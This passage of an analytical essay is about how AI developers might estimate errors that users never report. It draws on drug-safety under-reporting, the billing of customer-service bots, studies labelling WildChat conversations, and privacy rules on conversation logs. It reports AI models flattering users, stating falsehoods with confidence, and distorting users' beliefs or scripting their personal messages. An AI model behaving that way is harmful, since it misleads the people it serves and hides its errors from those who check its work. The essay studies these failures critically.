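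Doctors sometimes rely on the absence of later trouble instead of a definitive test. The radiology review describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 of them had the definitive test for a blood clot. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no later sign of one. That is reasonable if a clot would have produced signs in that time. A company that counts an answer as correct because the user never came back to complain makes the same assumption, usually with much less reason.

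### How much goes unreported in medicine

For comparison, researchers have measured under-reporting in drug safety, where regulators have long relied on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The 94% figure is old, but *Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*, a paper on Saudi Arabia, still uses it as the international benchmark.

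Serious drug reactions are sometimes reported more often than others, but most still go unreported. Studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs found that a median of 85% went unreported. In general practice, five studies found that 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions went unreported.

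The 6% of reactions that were reported corresponds to d × r in the formula. Doctors recognised some of the missing reactions but didn't report them, and others had never been connected with the drug. If 6% of an AI model's errors led to complaints and the other rates matched the table, silence would lower the chance of an error from 10% to 9.5%.

In a more recent comparison at a single Chinese hospital, *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, Hao, Du and colleagues (2026) identified 185 reactions among 500 cancer patients. A system that scanned prescriptions, laboratory results and images for abnormalities, with doctors confirming its findings, caught 160 of them, while voluntary reports caught 50. The system also found reactions sooner, after an average of 4.2 days rather than 10.7. Voluntary reporting did better here than in the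 median study in Hazell and Shakir's review, perhaps because hospitals watch cancer patients closely.

The rates for AI products could be higher or lower than these. Complaining about a chatbot takes less effort than filing a medical report. But a drug reaction often causes symptoms or an abnormal blood test, and a wrong notice period causes neither. The method is the useful lesson, because researchers learned the size of the gap only by looking for reactions instead of waiting for reports.

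### When a vendor gets paid for silence

Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from a business's customers, and it charges the business $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines two kinds of resolution. In a "confirmed resolution", the customer replied with something like "that helped". In an "assumed resolution", the customer left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the same for both, so a business can pay for a resolution that the customer never confirmed.

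A conversation can count as resolved even when the customer leaves unhappy. Sher says that the business pays if a customer is frustrated with the answer and goes away, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person. According to Fin's pricing page, when a business uses Fin with another company's helpdesk software, a conversation becomes an assumed resolution after 24 hours without a reply.

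Intercom generally doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person at any point, or if Fin's last message was a question the customer never answered. It also removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period. But according to Sher, a conversation can still count as resolved if the customer asks for a person, is first asked for more details, and then gives up.

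The refund also depends on where the customer returns. In the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, started by evidueMaker (2026), users discuss customers who read Fin's answer, find it unhelpful and then send an email or start a new chat. Nothing connects the new request to the old conversation, so the charge stands. It's hard to tell how common this is. One participant, whose company has about 2,000 conversations a month, audited them and typically found only a handful that were counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin's answer was good but the customer hadn't followed it or hadn't liked it. This is one person's account, and several others in the thread were building or selling auditing tools, but it is a reason not to conclude that most assumed resolutions are false.

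Zendesk, a competitor, uses a different rule under the tiers it introduced in May 2026. After a customer has been silent for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation to assess whether the agent dealt with the request. Conversations that pass are "verified resolutions", which Zendesk charges for, and the rest are "contained resolutions", which are free. The business should therefore pay nothing when a customer leaves after an obviously useless reply. But the model works from the text of the conversation, so an answer that is clear, relevant and wrong could easily pass.

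The change also affected the automated resolution rate that businesses see. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the rate used to count only verified resolutions and now counts contained ones as well. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions and another 200 are contained, the old formula gives 40% and the new one gives 60%. Zendesk warned customers that their rate might rise. In *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters*, it criticises platforms that log a resolution after a fixed time whether or not the customer got what they needed, a problem that its own billing avoids better than its new rate does.

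Neither company's resolution rate measures accuracy. If Fin had the error and complaint rates in the table, Intercom would charge a business about $975 for 985 wrong answers in every 10,000 conversations. Fewer errors may go unnoticed in customer service, since a customer whose password still doesn't work will usually notice. Wrong answers about refund deadlines or warranty terms are more worrying, because the customer leaves satisfied.

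### Would customers leave a product that was often wrong?

A developer might reply that this arithmetic considers only single answers, whereas customers use these products every day and would eventually find out and leave if the answers were often wrong.

Repeated use makes a user more likely to notice at least one error. With an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 30%, a user notices an error in 3% of answers. After 50 answers, the chance of having noticed at least one is 78%. The user can then cancel a subscription instead of reporting the error, so the low reporting rate no longer matters. Some buyers are experts. A law firm, for example, can test a product on contracts its lawyers already know, and its decision not to buy may protect less expert customers. When several products compete, users can also compare answers and switch.

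This is a good argument that a popular product doesn't constantly make errors its users can see, but a much weaker one about errors they can't see. If the detection rate is 1% instead of 30%, the chance of noticing at least one error in 50 answers falls from 78% to about 5%. Economists distinguish between experience goods, such as wine, whose quality buyers discover by using them, and credence goods, whose quality may stay unclear even after use. A recipe from a chatbot is an experience good, while a summary of a contract that the user will never read is closer to a credence good.

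Markets for credence goods don't reliably punish bad sellers. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment with 936 participants in which letting sellers build a reputation had little influence. Liability, which required sellers to provide a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem, mattered most. The parallel with AI is loose, because the sellers in the experiment knew what each buyer needed, while an AI company may not know that an answer is wrong.

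Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested a choice closer to the one AI users face. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, and in each round they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, people learned only a little from experience, and they relied on AI too much when poor systems were common. Telling them each system's accuracy helped considerably. The experiment deliberately made learning difficult by simulating a market so large that a bad experience with one system was little guide to the next. A person who uses the same chatbot for a year has a better chance to learn. But people also avoided good systems. Even with full information, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Customers' leaving is therefore not clear evidence of errors either.

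Comparing rival products helps only when they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that this overlap was greater for more accurate models. In an extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Those models are now old, and the results come from test questions rather than customers' documents. Still, if the manager had pasted her contract into a second chatbot and got the same answer of thirty days, she would have been more confident in the mistake.

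People may also return to a product because of a fault in it. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated flattering or overly agreeable responses as better, had more trust in the model that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. Some customers also stay with a product they know to be unreliable, because a draft that is wrong one time in ten can still save them time.

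The argument is strongest for expert buyers. A law firm that has checked 500 summaries against the contracts knows something about how accurate the summaries are, and its decision to renew reflects that. But a renewal alone doesn't show whether the customer checked anything, so a developer that wants to rely on such customers should ask for the results of their checks.

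## Estimating unreported failures from conversation logs

If a developer can't rely on customers to check its model's answers, it can review the conversations itself. For each transcript, a reader judges whether the AI failed and whether the user showed any sign of the failure. The share of failures with no such sign is an estimate of 1 − dr, the chance that an error goes unreported. This method works without user complaints, but the reader must be able to recognise errors. For hundreds of thousands of transcripts, the reader is usually another AI model.

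### Labelling 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof tried this on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. A follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), describes the method's two stages. First, three models, two versions of Claude and one of GPT, separately read each transcript and tag it with signals such as an unmet request, unwarranted confidence, a contradiction or a correction from the user. The models wrote the tagging rules over several rounds, with guidance from the researchers. One of the Claude models then uses all the tags to judge whether the conversation contains a visible failure, an invisible one, a mixture of the two, or none.

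The models found a failure in 63% of the 100,000 conversations. Of those failures, 79% (about 50,000) were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign that something had gone wrong. Another 12% (about 7,600) were visible, and 9% (about 5,700) were mixed.

The final model also sorts the invisible and mixed failures into eight types, and one conversation can have several. The table's last column shows what each type's definition implies about whether the user noticed the failure.

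| Type | What happens | Did the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with too much certainty, and the user accepts it | No |
| Silent mismatch | The AI gives a plausible answer to a different question | Probably not |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the original request | Unclear |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the AI keeps giving much the same answer | Yes |
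| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it | Unclear |
| Walkaway | The conversation stops with the request unmet | Unclear |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user spots a problem and fixes part of it | Often |
| Mystery failure | The request was not met and no other type fits | Unclear |

The practice manager's summary would be a confidence trap. In an earlier version of the analysis, drift was the most common type, and both drift and the confidence trap were more common than visible failures. Visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users can run the code and are often experts.

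### No overt sign

Only the first two types clearly describe a user who leaves with a wrong or irrelevant answer without knowing it. In a death spiral, the user has plainly noticed the failure, but the case can still be counted if it falls in the mixed group or if the user only repeats the request.

It is hard to tell whether a user noticed an error, as one of the labelled conversations shows. A user asks which US city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model answers Baltimore. The user asks for the number and gets 348 homicides, then asks about Chicago and gets 492. When the user asks again which city had the most, the model answers Chicago and doesn't mention Baltimore. The annotator marked this as a confidence trap and a contradiction unravel. The user never objected, but may well have been checking the first answer by asking about Chicago.

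The length of the conversation matters even more. A user who sends one request and leaves records no reaction in the transcript, so any failure in that conversation is invisible by definition. Among conversations with more than one exchange, 50% of failures were invisible. If the share was 100% in single-exchange conversations, the overall figure of 79% implies that about 58% of all failures occurred in them. Some of those users believed a wrong answer, while others saw at once that it was useless and left.

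Counting a conversation tagged as abandoned as a failure also requires guessing why it ended. The tag covers users who stopped after an unhelpful answer, but also transcripts that break off in the middle of a response, possibly because the connection was lost.

The 79% combines errors that users didn't notice with errors they noticed but didn't mention, in unknown proportions, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors go unnoticed. The 50% figure is probably more useful to a developer deciding what to do, because those users stayed in the conversation and could have objected. It still leaves out people who, like the manager, got a quick, convincing answer and had no reason to write again.

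### What an AI annotator can and can't see

The annotators had the transcript and what they had learned in training. That was enough for the Baltimore case because the two figures in the transcript contradict each other. If the user had stopped after the first answer, an annotator would have needed to know the crime statistics to judge it.

In another conversation, a user asks whether someone who has just started a job in Stockholm can take parental leave. The model replies that they generally can and describes Sweden's 480-day system. Claude Opus 4.6, which was checking the labels, treated this as a factual error because the answer left out a minimum length of employment. Someone would have to look up Swedish law to settle the point. If the checker applied the rules for benefit payments to the right to take leave, it counted a correct answer as a failure.

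The manager's summary would be an easier case if the log included the contract, because an annotator could compare "thirty days" with the clause. Without the contract, the annotator would see a clear summary and a satisfied customer, which is what the telemetry showed.

Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 review 1,038 conversations that the pipeline had marked as failing to meet the user's request. It confirmed 93% of them and found another 2% plausible, which suggests few false alarms, at least as judged by a similar model. But the check covered only conversations already marked as failures, so it suffers from verification bias and can't show how many failures the annotators missed.

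Some of the results also depended on which model did the labeling. When the researchers had two other models label 2,000 transcripts, Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same mix of failure types as the original annotator, while GPT-5.2 labeled many more conversations "mystery failure". The researchers think GPT-5.2 was worse at the task and assigned too few tags. They may be right, but there was no ground truth to check this against. They also acknowledge that the same system labels both the signals and the overall quality, so what it misses in one it is likely to miss in the other.

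Missed errors and false alarms bias the measured invisible share in opposite directions. An error that looks right to the user may also look right to the annotator and go uncounted, which would make the measured share too low. False alarms make it too high, because a user who got a good answer has nothing to object to, so almost every false alarm is counted as an invisible failure.

The effect of false alarms grows as models improve. Suppose that an annotator catches every real failure but also flags 5% of good conversations, and that users object to 40% of real failures whichever model they use:

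| Per 1,000 conversations | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 20 |
| Real failures with no objection | 60 | 12 |
| Good conversations flagged by mistake | 45 | 49 |
| Measured failure rate | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| True invisible share | 60% | 60% |
| Measured invisible share | 72% | 88% |

The newer model makes a fifth as many errors as the older one, and users catch the same proportion of them, yet its failures appear harder to notice.

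### Newer models and missing replies

WildChat's answers in this study came from models of 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had three recent models answer the users' requests and labelled the new answers in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, and the mix of types looked similar. (The starting figure is lower than the 63% for the full dataset, so the fall is meaningful only within this comparison.)

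The drop in failures is the stronger result, so the 63% should not be quoted as the error rate of a current product. The invisible share is much weaker evidence because no real user replied to the new answers. A user might have objected, asked for a correction or left satisfied, and the data can't show which. At failure rates this low, false alarms could also account for a good part of the remaining failures.

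An earlier version of the study had approached the same question with a forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 read the 1,038 failed conversations and judged that in 94% of them the problem would probably or definitely persist with a much more capable model. Its main reason was that most failures came from habits that better knowledge wouldn't change, above all producing a fluent answer instead of asking what the user meant. When newer models answered, the failure rate fell by more than three quarters. The comparison is imperfect, because the two sets of conversations were different and a habit can persist without ruining the answer. Still, the forecast looks poor, which is a good reason to test a new model rather than ask another model to predict how it would do.

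Both researchers work at Bigspin AI, and Potts is also at Stanford. According to Bigspin AI's *llms.txt*, a company description written for AI systems in April 2026, its product detects "conversation failures that standard monitoring misses". The company therefore benefits if product teams believe such failures are common. The researchers have published their code and data, so a sceptic could have people label a few hundred of the conversations, ideally with experts labelling those on harder subjects.

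### Users who push back

In the follow-up study, Potts and Sudhof examined which users make failures visible. They drew 1,000 English-language conversations a month from a larger version of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. They removed conversations that used a viral prompt for making images and others that seem to have come from a bot in a gaming chat, which left 20,969. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how skilfully each user worked with the AI, from minimal to high fluency. It rated users higher for refining a request over several messages and lower for passively accepting answers.

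The most fluent users had more failures, with at least one in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But only 22.1% of the fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 85.6% for the least fluent. Multiplying the rates gives the following picture:

| Per 1,000 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| With a failure | 240 | 640 |
| Invisible failure | 205 | 141 |
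| Visible failure | 29 | 378 |
| Mixed | 6 | 121 |

The two groups' rates of invisible failures, 205 and 141 per thousand conversations, are closer than the percentages suggest. Visible failures differ much more. They are 13 times as common among the fluent users, partly because these users attempt harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

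A developer that listens mainly to engaged users will therefore get a distorted picture of where failures happen. Suppose 5% of conversations come from the most fluent users and 95% from the least fluent. The fluent users would produce about 41% of the visible failures but only 3.5% of the invisible ones. The developer would hear mostly about long, complicated tasks, even though most failures happen in short, simple ones.

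If the developer studies the fluent group, finds that 22% of its failures are invisible, and uses that figure to correct the total for all users, the estimate will be far too low. In 1,000 conversations, about 58 failures would show some overt sign. The correction would raise that to 74, when the real number is 260. Beta testers, user panel members and people who fill in feedback forms are all likely to be more engaged than typical users.

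The size of the gap is doubtful, though, because the fluency rating and the failure label come from the same transcript and partly reflect the same behavior. A user who objects to a wrong answer makes the failure visible and also looks more fluent. Passive acceptance, which leaves the failure invisible, was the strongest single indicator of the two lowest fluency ratings, so some of the difference between 22.1% and 85.6% results from how fluency and visibility were measured.

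Potts and Sudhof also ran regressions that controlled for conversation length, task complexity, the number of fluent behaviours and differences between subject areas. Fluency still predicted both visible failure and success. This deals with the objection that fluent users simply have longer conversations, but it can't remove the overlap in the labels. A cleaner test would measure people's skill separately, then plant known errors and record who catches them.

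The ratings also describe conversations, not people, so an expert who asks for a quick translation and leaves would probably get a low rating. Fluency here means skill with AI, since the researchers didn't measure what users knew about the subject. A manager who is good at prompting might ask for the summary in a better format, check that it covers every section, and still not know that the notice period is wrong.

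### False beliefs and thumbs-up ratings

In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group used AI annotators to find conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting a message to a partner. They measured how common these were in 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, and used more than 500,000 rated conversations to study trends and ratings.

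A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, using a tool that hid individual conversations from the researchers. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations. It also checked for signs that the harm had happened. The user seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, and to have acted on Claude's words in a way that went against their own values in 0.018%, or about 270.

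These rates are far below the 63% in WildChat mainly because the researchers counted different things. A recipe that ignored a request for a vegan dish could count as a failure in WildChat, but not here. A wrong date wouldn't count either, unless the user showed some sign of having come to believe it.

The researchers expect the rates of actual harm to be higher than their estimates. They looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect cases where a user sent a message Claude had drafted, regretted it the next day and never came back to mention it. The manager who discovered her mistake in June would have left no sign of it in the March transcript. The screening model also dropped just over 10% of the conversations rated moderate or severe.

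Unlike the WildChat labels, these were compared with human judgements, and more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test, because on a four-level scale an annotator that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the results as precise estimates.

Users who had apparently adopted a false belief rated their conversations above average, and most still held the belief when the transcript ended. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of distortion also had more thumbs-up ratings than average. However, ratings were well below average where users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgements against their own values.

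The annotator often recognised harmful actions by the user's regret, in phrases such as "it wasn't me". Low ratings are to be expected from a group selected partly because its members complained. The group mostly leaves out people who sent a bad message and were pleased with it, or who regretted it and told nobody. The ratings therefore don't show that people find out about a bad answer once they act on it.

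The ratings also apply to whole conversations. Someone who spends fifty messages on a family quarrel and gives a thumbs-up may be rating Claude's patience or one helpful paragraph, rather than the passage that misled them. The researchers also don't know how the same people would have rated an answer that challenged their beliefs. People who seek confirmation may give high ratings whatever the answer. The pattern held across subject areas, so popular topics are unlikely to explain it. The researchers conclude only that if users had noticed these problems and disliked them, the ratings should have shown it.

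Anthropic adds in its summary of the research that people tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad, so the rated set probably contains too many of both. This also affects trends over time, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period and the researchers had to use rated ones to look back to late 2024. Among these, the share with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose over the following year, especially after May 2025.

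One possible reason for the rise is that the model got better at other tasks. Suppose that 1,000 people rate a conversation in a month, 500 of them because of a basic failure such as broken code, and that 50 of the other conversations involve distorted beliefs. If an update halves the basic failures and the users who no longer encounter them don't rate their conversations, 750 ratings remain. The share with distorted beliefs then rises from 5% to 6.7%, although there are still 50 such conversations. The researchers also suggest that different people may be using Claude or that people may be confiding in it more, but they couldn't determine which explanation was right. Sensitive subjects did become more common among the rated conversations, but the rate of distortion also rose within those subjects, so the change in topics can't be the whole explanation.

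## How privacy rules limit what developers can inspect

The WildChat studies were possible because users had agreed to share their logs. A developer that wants to check its own customers' conversations often faces different rules for keeping them, letting staff read them, and training models on them. For example, a company may store a conversation for thirty days in a form that none of its employees can open, or it can promise not to train on customers' data while keeping that data for years.

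### Storage, reading and training

The table summarises Anthropic's terms between June and November 2026, with open-weight models added for comparison.

| Kind of use | What the developer stores | Who on its staff can read it | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account, training allowed | Chats for up to 5 years, de-identified | A few people involved in training | Yes |
| Consumer account, training refused | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Restricted, especially for unrated chats | Only rated or flagged chats |
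| Business chat account | Same as the row above | Restricted, especially for unrated chats | Only if someone rates a chat or opts in |
| API | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days | Restricted | Only if the customer agrees |
| API with zero data retention | Nothing after the reply, with exceptions | Only the exceptions | Only if the customer agrees |
| Another company's cloud | Often nothing, because the cloud company holds the records | Depends on the cloud company's terms | Only if the customer agrees |
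| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | Nothing | Nobody | Only what the customer sends |

Flagged chats are an exception in most rows. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its rules. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* states that when consumers allow training, the company removes the link to their user ID before anyone reviews their chats.

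Users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans share data for training unless they opt out, according to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out applies only to new conversations, and users can still keep their chat history, so opting out doesn't stop OpenAI from storing conversations.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on business customers' data by default. OpenAI has followed this rule for its API since 1 March 2023. It still keeps API logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes automatic deletion of API data within 30 days as standard, but *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both could be true if Anthropic usually deletes content well before the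 limit, but a customer can't tell how long Anthropic keeps a prompt.

Data deleted after thirty days may be gone before anyone discovers an error. If the bookkeeping firm used an API on those terms, the developer would have deleted its copy of the cleaning contract and the faulty summary by 31 March, two days before the deadline for giving notice and two months before the manager learned of the mistake. The firm may keep its own copy for longer, but the developer can see it only if the firm shares it.

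Under zero data retention, the developer usually has no stored data to inspect, even the next day. Anthropic's version doesn't cover features that require storage, such as batch processing and uploaded files, and it makes exceptions for flagged content and legal requirements. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it must report by law, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). ChatGPT's consumer plans have never had zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

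Usage statistics can outlast the content they describe. If metrics logging is on in Claude Code, Anthropic may keep productivity data even for a customer with zero data retention. Anthropic could then know how much a bank's programmers use the tool but be unable to check the code the tool wrote for them.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with two fallback arrangements. Under Private Retention, it keeps encrypted logs but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, staff may read content that classifiers flag as a possible breach of OpenAI's rules. Nobody would find the manager's summary under either arrangement, since it broke no rule.

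In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of conversations by default for its strongest models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Its *Covered Models* lists these as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors. The company wanted to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no staff can open the retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access when the safety systems flag something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic therefore holds a month of recent business conversations that could contain many wrong answers, but it keeps them to look for misuse.

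Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic also offered eligible customers temporary zero retention until the system was ready. The public beta began in late November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*; Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

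Customers who reach a model through another company's cloud may leave no records with the developer. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data, and any retained conversations from the Covered Models stay in Amazon's cloud. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data under its own terms. Google Cloud also offers one Claude service managed by Google and another managed by Anthropic. To estimate how much of its traffic it can check, a developer therefore needs to know which cloud and which service each customer bought.

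Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own machines. The developer then doesn't see conversations or usage statistics unless whoever runs the model sends them. The developer may not even know how many people use it.

### The 2025 change and the people who opt out

Until 2025, Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats by default. A July 2025 version of Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai* gives two exceptions, for chats that users submitted as feedback and chats flagged for safety review.

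On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would ask users of Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they couldn't continue using Claude until they chose. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep their new and resumed chats for five years instead of thirty days. The change didn't apply to business accounts or the API.

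Anthropic presented its new terms, which allow training on conversations unless the user turns the setting off, as giving users a choice. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The second description is more useful for the evidence on errors because people often leave default settings unchanged, so an opt-out rule probably gives Anthropic many more conversations than asking for volunteers would.

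Later revisions seem to have kept users' choice to opt out of training. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists changes in January and July 2026 that mostly concern health data, connected apps and checks on age or identity. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, found another version, effective 10 September 2026, which still states that users can opt out.

People who opt out are unlikely to be a random sample. Someone who discusses a lawsuit or an illness with a chatbot has more reason to opt out than someone who asks for recipes. People can also keep individual conversations out of training with Claude's Incognito chats or ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, and they are likely to do this for the most sensitive ones.

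Suppose 10% of conversations concern confidential documents, and the model makes a mistake in 12% of those and 4% of the rest. The overall error rate is 4.8%. If users withhold 60% of the confidential conversations and 20% of the others, the error rate among the remaining conversations is only slightly lower, at 4.4%, but the developer has lost 60% of the conversations in which the model is most likely to make a mistake. The developer could correct the overall figure by giving the remaining confidential conversations more weight, if it knew what share of all conversations were confidential. The correction would still fail if the withheld documents were longer or more complicated than the shared ones.

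No public figure seems to exist for how many users opt out of training, and the companies' retention pages don't give the share of traffic under zero data retention. The closest figures are in OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026), which reports that users worldwide made about 1.6 million requests for access to their data and 752,000 requests for deletion in 2024. These figures don't include training opt-outs, so outsiders can't tell what share of users a developer's sample leaves out.

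### What a rating preserves

Rating an answer removes some of these limits. Anthropic can keep a rated Claude conversation for up to five years (the period was ten years in 2024) and may train on it, even if the user has refused training or has a business account. Anthropic says business administrators can prevent this by turning off the rating buttons for their whole organisation.

For business customers and for consumers who refuse training, the evidence kept longest therefore comes mainly from people who chose to rate. The study of rated Claude conversations found that users who have come to believe something false tend to rate generously. This means some of the errors kept longest are in conversations that users rated positively.

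The stored conversation may also lack the source a reviewer needs to check an answer. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connectors, which let Claude read files in services such as Google Drive. If the manager had opened her contract through a connector and clicked the thumbs-up, the stored copy would contain the answer "thirty days" but might not contain the clause that proves it wrong. If she had pasted in the contract, a reviewer could check the answer against it.

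Anthropic also unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. These protections are sensible, but they make it hard to learn what happened after the conversation. If the manager came back in June and asked Claude how to get out of the renewal, someone reviewing her rated conversation from March couldn't connect the two conversations or ask her what happened.

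### What remains of a million answers

In this hypothetical example with invented figures, a developer's models write a million answers in a month. The developer reads only conversations that users have agreed to share.

| Restriction | Answers removed | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Customers run an open-weight version themselves | 150,000 | 850,000 |
| Another company's cloud holds the records | 150,000 | 700,000 |
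| Customers have zero data retention | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Other business and API customers haven't agreed to share | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Consumers have refused training or used a private chat | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| The answer relies on a document missing from the record | 60,000 | 240,000 |

The developer has copies of 600,000 or more answers, at least for a while, but can properly check only 240,000. Ratings would let it check very few of the rest. If consumers who opted out of training rated 0.6% of their 100,000 answers, as the Google programmers did with theirs, the developer could check only 600 more.

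Suppose that 4% of the 400,000 consumer answers are wrong, whether or not the user shares them, and 8% of the 600,000 others. The model then makes 64,000 errors in the month, a rate of 6.4%. A careful audit of the 240,000 answers would give a rate of 4%, because about 85% of the errors are in conversations that the developer can't properly check and the rate is higher outside the consumer product. If the developer published 4% as the model's error rate, it would be reporting the rate for its consumer product alone and understating the overall rate.

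### Analysing conversations without reading them

Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, summarizes conversations for staff who aren't allowed to open them. A language model reads each conversation and writes short answers to set questions, such as what the user wanted ("asks for a summary of a service contract"). Software then converts these answers into lists of numbers, with similar answers getting similar numbers, and uses the numbers to group them. A language model, instructed to leave out private details, writes a title and a summary for each group. The system removes groups that are too small, checks the summaries for anything that could identify a person, and sorts the groups under broader headings. Staff see the headings, the summaries and the number of conversations in each group.

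The summaries can be specific. One in *Who's in Charge?* describes users who asked Claude to write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude gave them exact wording and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The researchers could learn this, and roughly what Claude was doing wrong, without reading anyone's messages.

A similar analysis could help a developer find errors that users notice. If its set questions included whether the user had corrected the answer, it might produce a group titled "users correct dates in contract summaries", which would give engineers a reason to test those summaries. The analysis could also show how common contract questions are, which the developer needs to know to reweight a sample after opt-outs.

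The manager's conversation would be harder to find. She didn't correct anything, so her summary would be grouped with thousands of good ones about service contracts. Staff could have the language model compare the summary with the contract, but the result would depend on how the model read the clause, and they couldn't open the conversation to check. An unusual error might also fall in a group so small that the system removes the group.

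Even a developer who read the whole conversation perfectly would not see the cleaning company's reply in June, because it went to the manager, not to the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* analysed each transcript separately because of privacy restrictions.

Two systems from 2026 analyse more than one transcript at a time. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed in August, runs automated checks across related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the risk's category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share more. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags to the customer.

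Both systems look for misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen passwords. In principle, a developer could build a similar system for errors. An automated reviewer might link the March summary to a June question about a refused cancellation, show the bookkeeping firm which answer to check, and report to the developer only that a contract summary had probably been wrong. The reviewer would have to keep records for more than three months, and it would miss any customer who dealt with the problem outside the software.

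### Why customers want the limits

The customers who worked with Anthropic on its safeguards had practical reasons for refusing to let it retain their data. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports, and have their own staff trained and cleared to handle such material. A company that lets another supplier store its customers' data may have to notify all those customers and change its contracts. The risk for the dental practice is that the manager pastes into the chatbot a letter about a patient who never agreed to let an AI company's engineers read it.

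Looser privacy rules might not produce better evidence. If people expected strangers to read their chats, some would leave out the details needed to check an answer, and others would stop using the product for sensitive work. The developer could then read more conversations but would learn less about the subjects where it most needs to know the AI's error rate.

Privacy limits can still make errors harder to investigate. Willison describes how Anthropic's privacy controls slowed a fault investigation in 2025. The problem is probably worst for contracts, medical records and company accounts, where mistakes are serious and confidentiality is strictest. But confidentiality doesn't always require immediate deletion. Anthropic's arrangement for US health data relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and customers who use it don't also need zero data retention.

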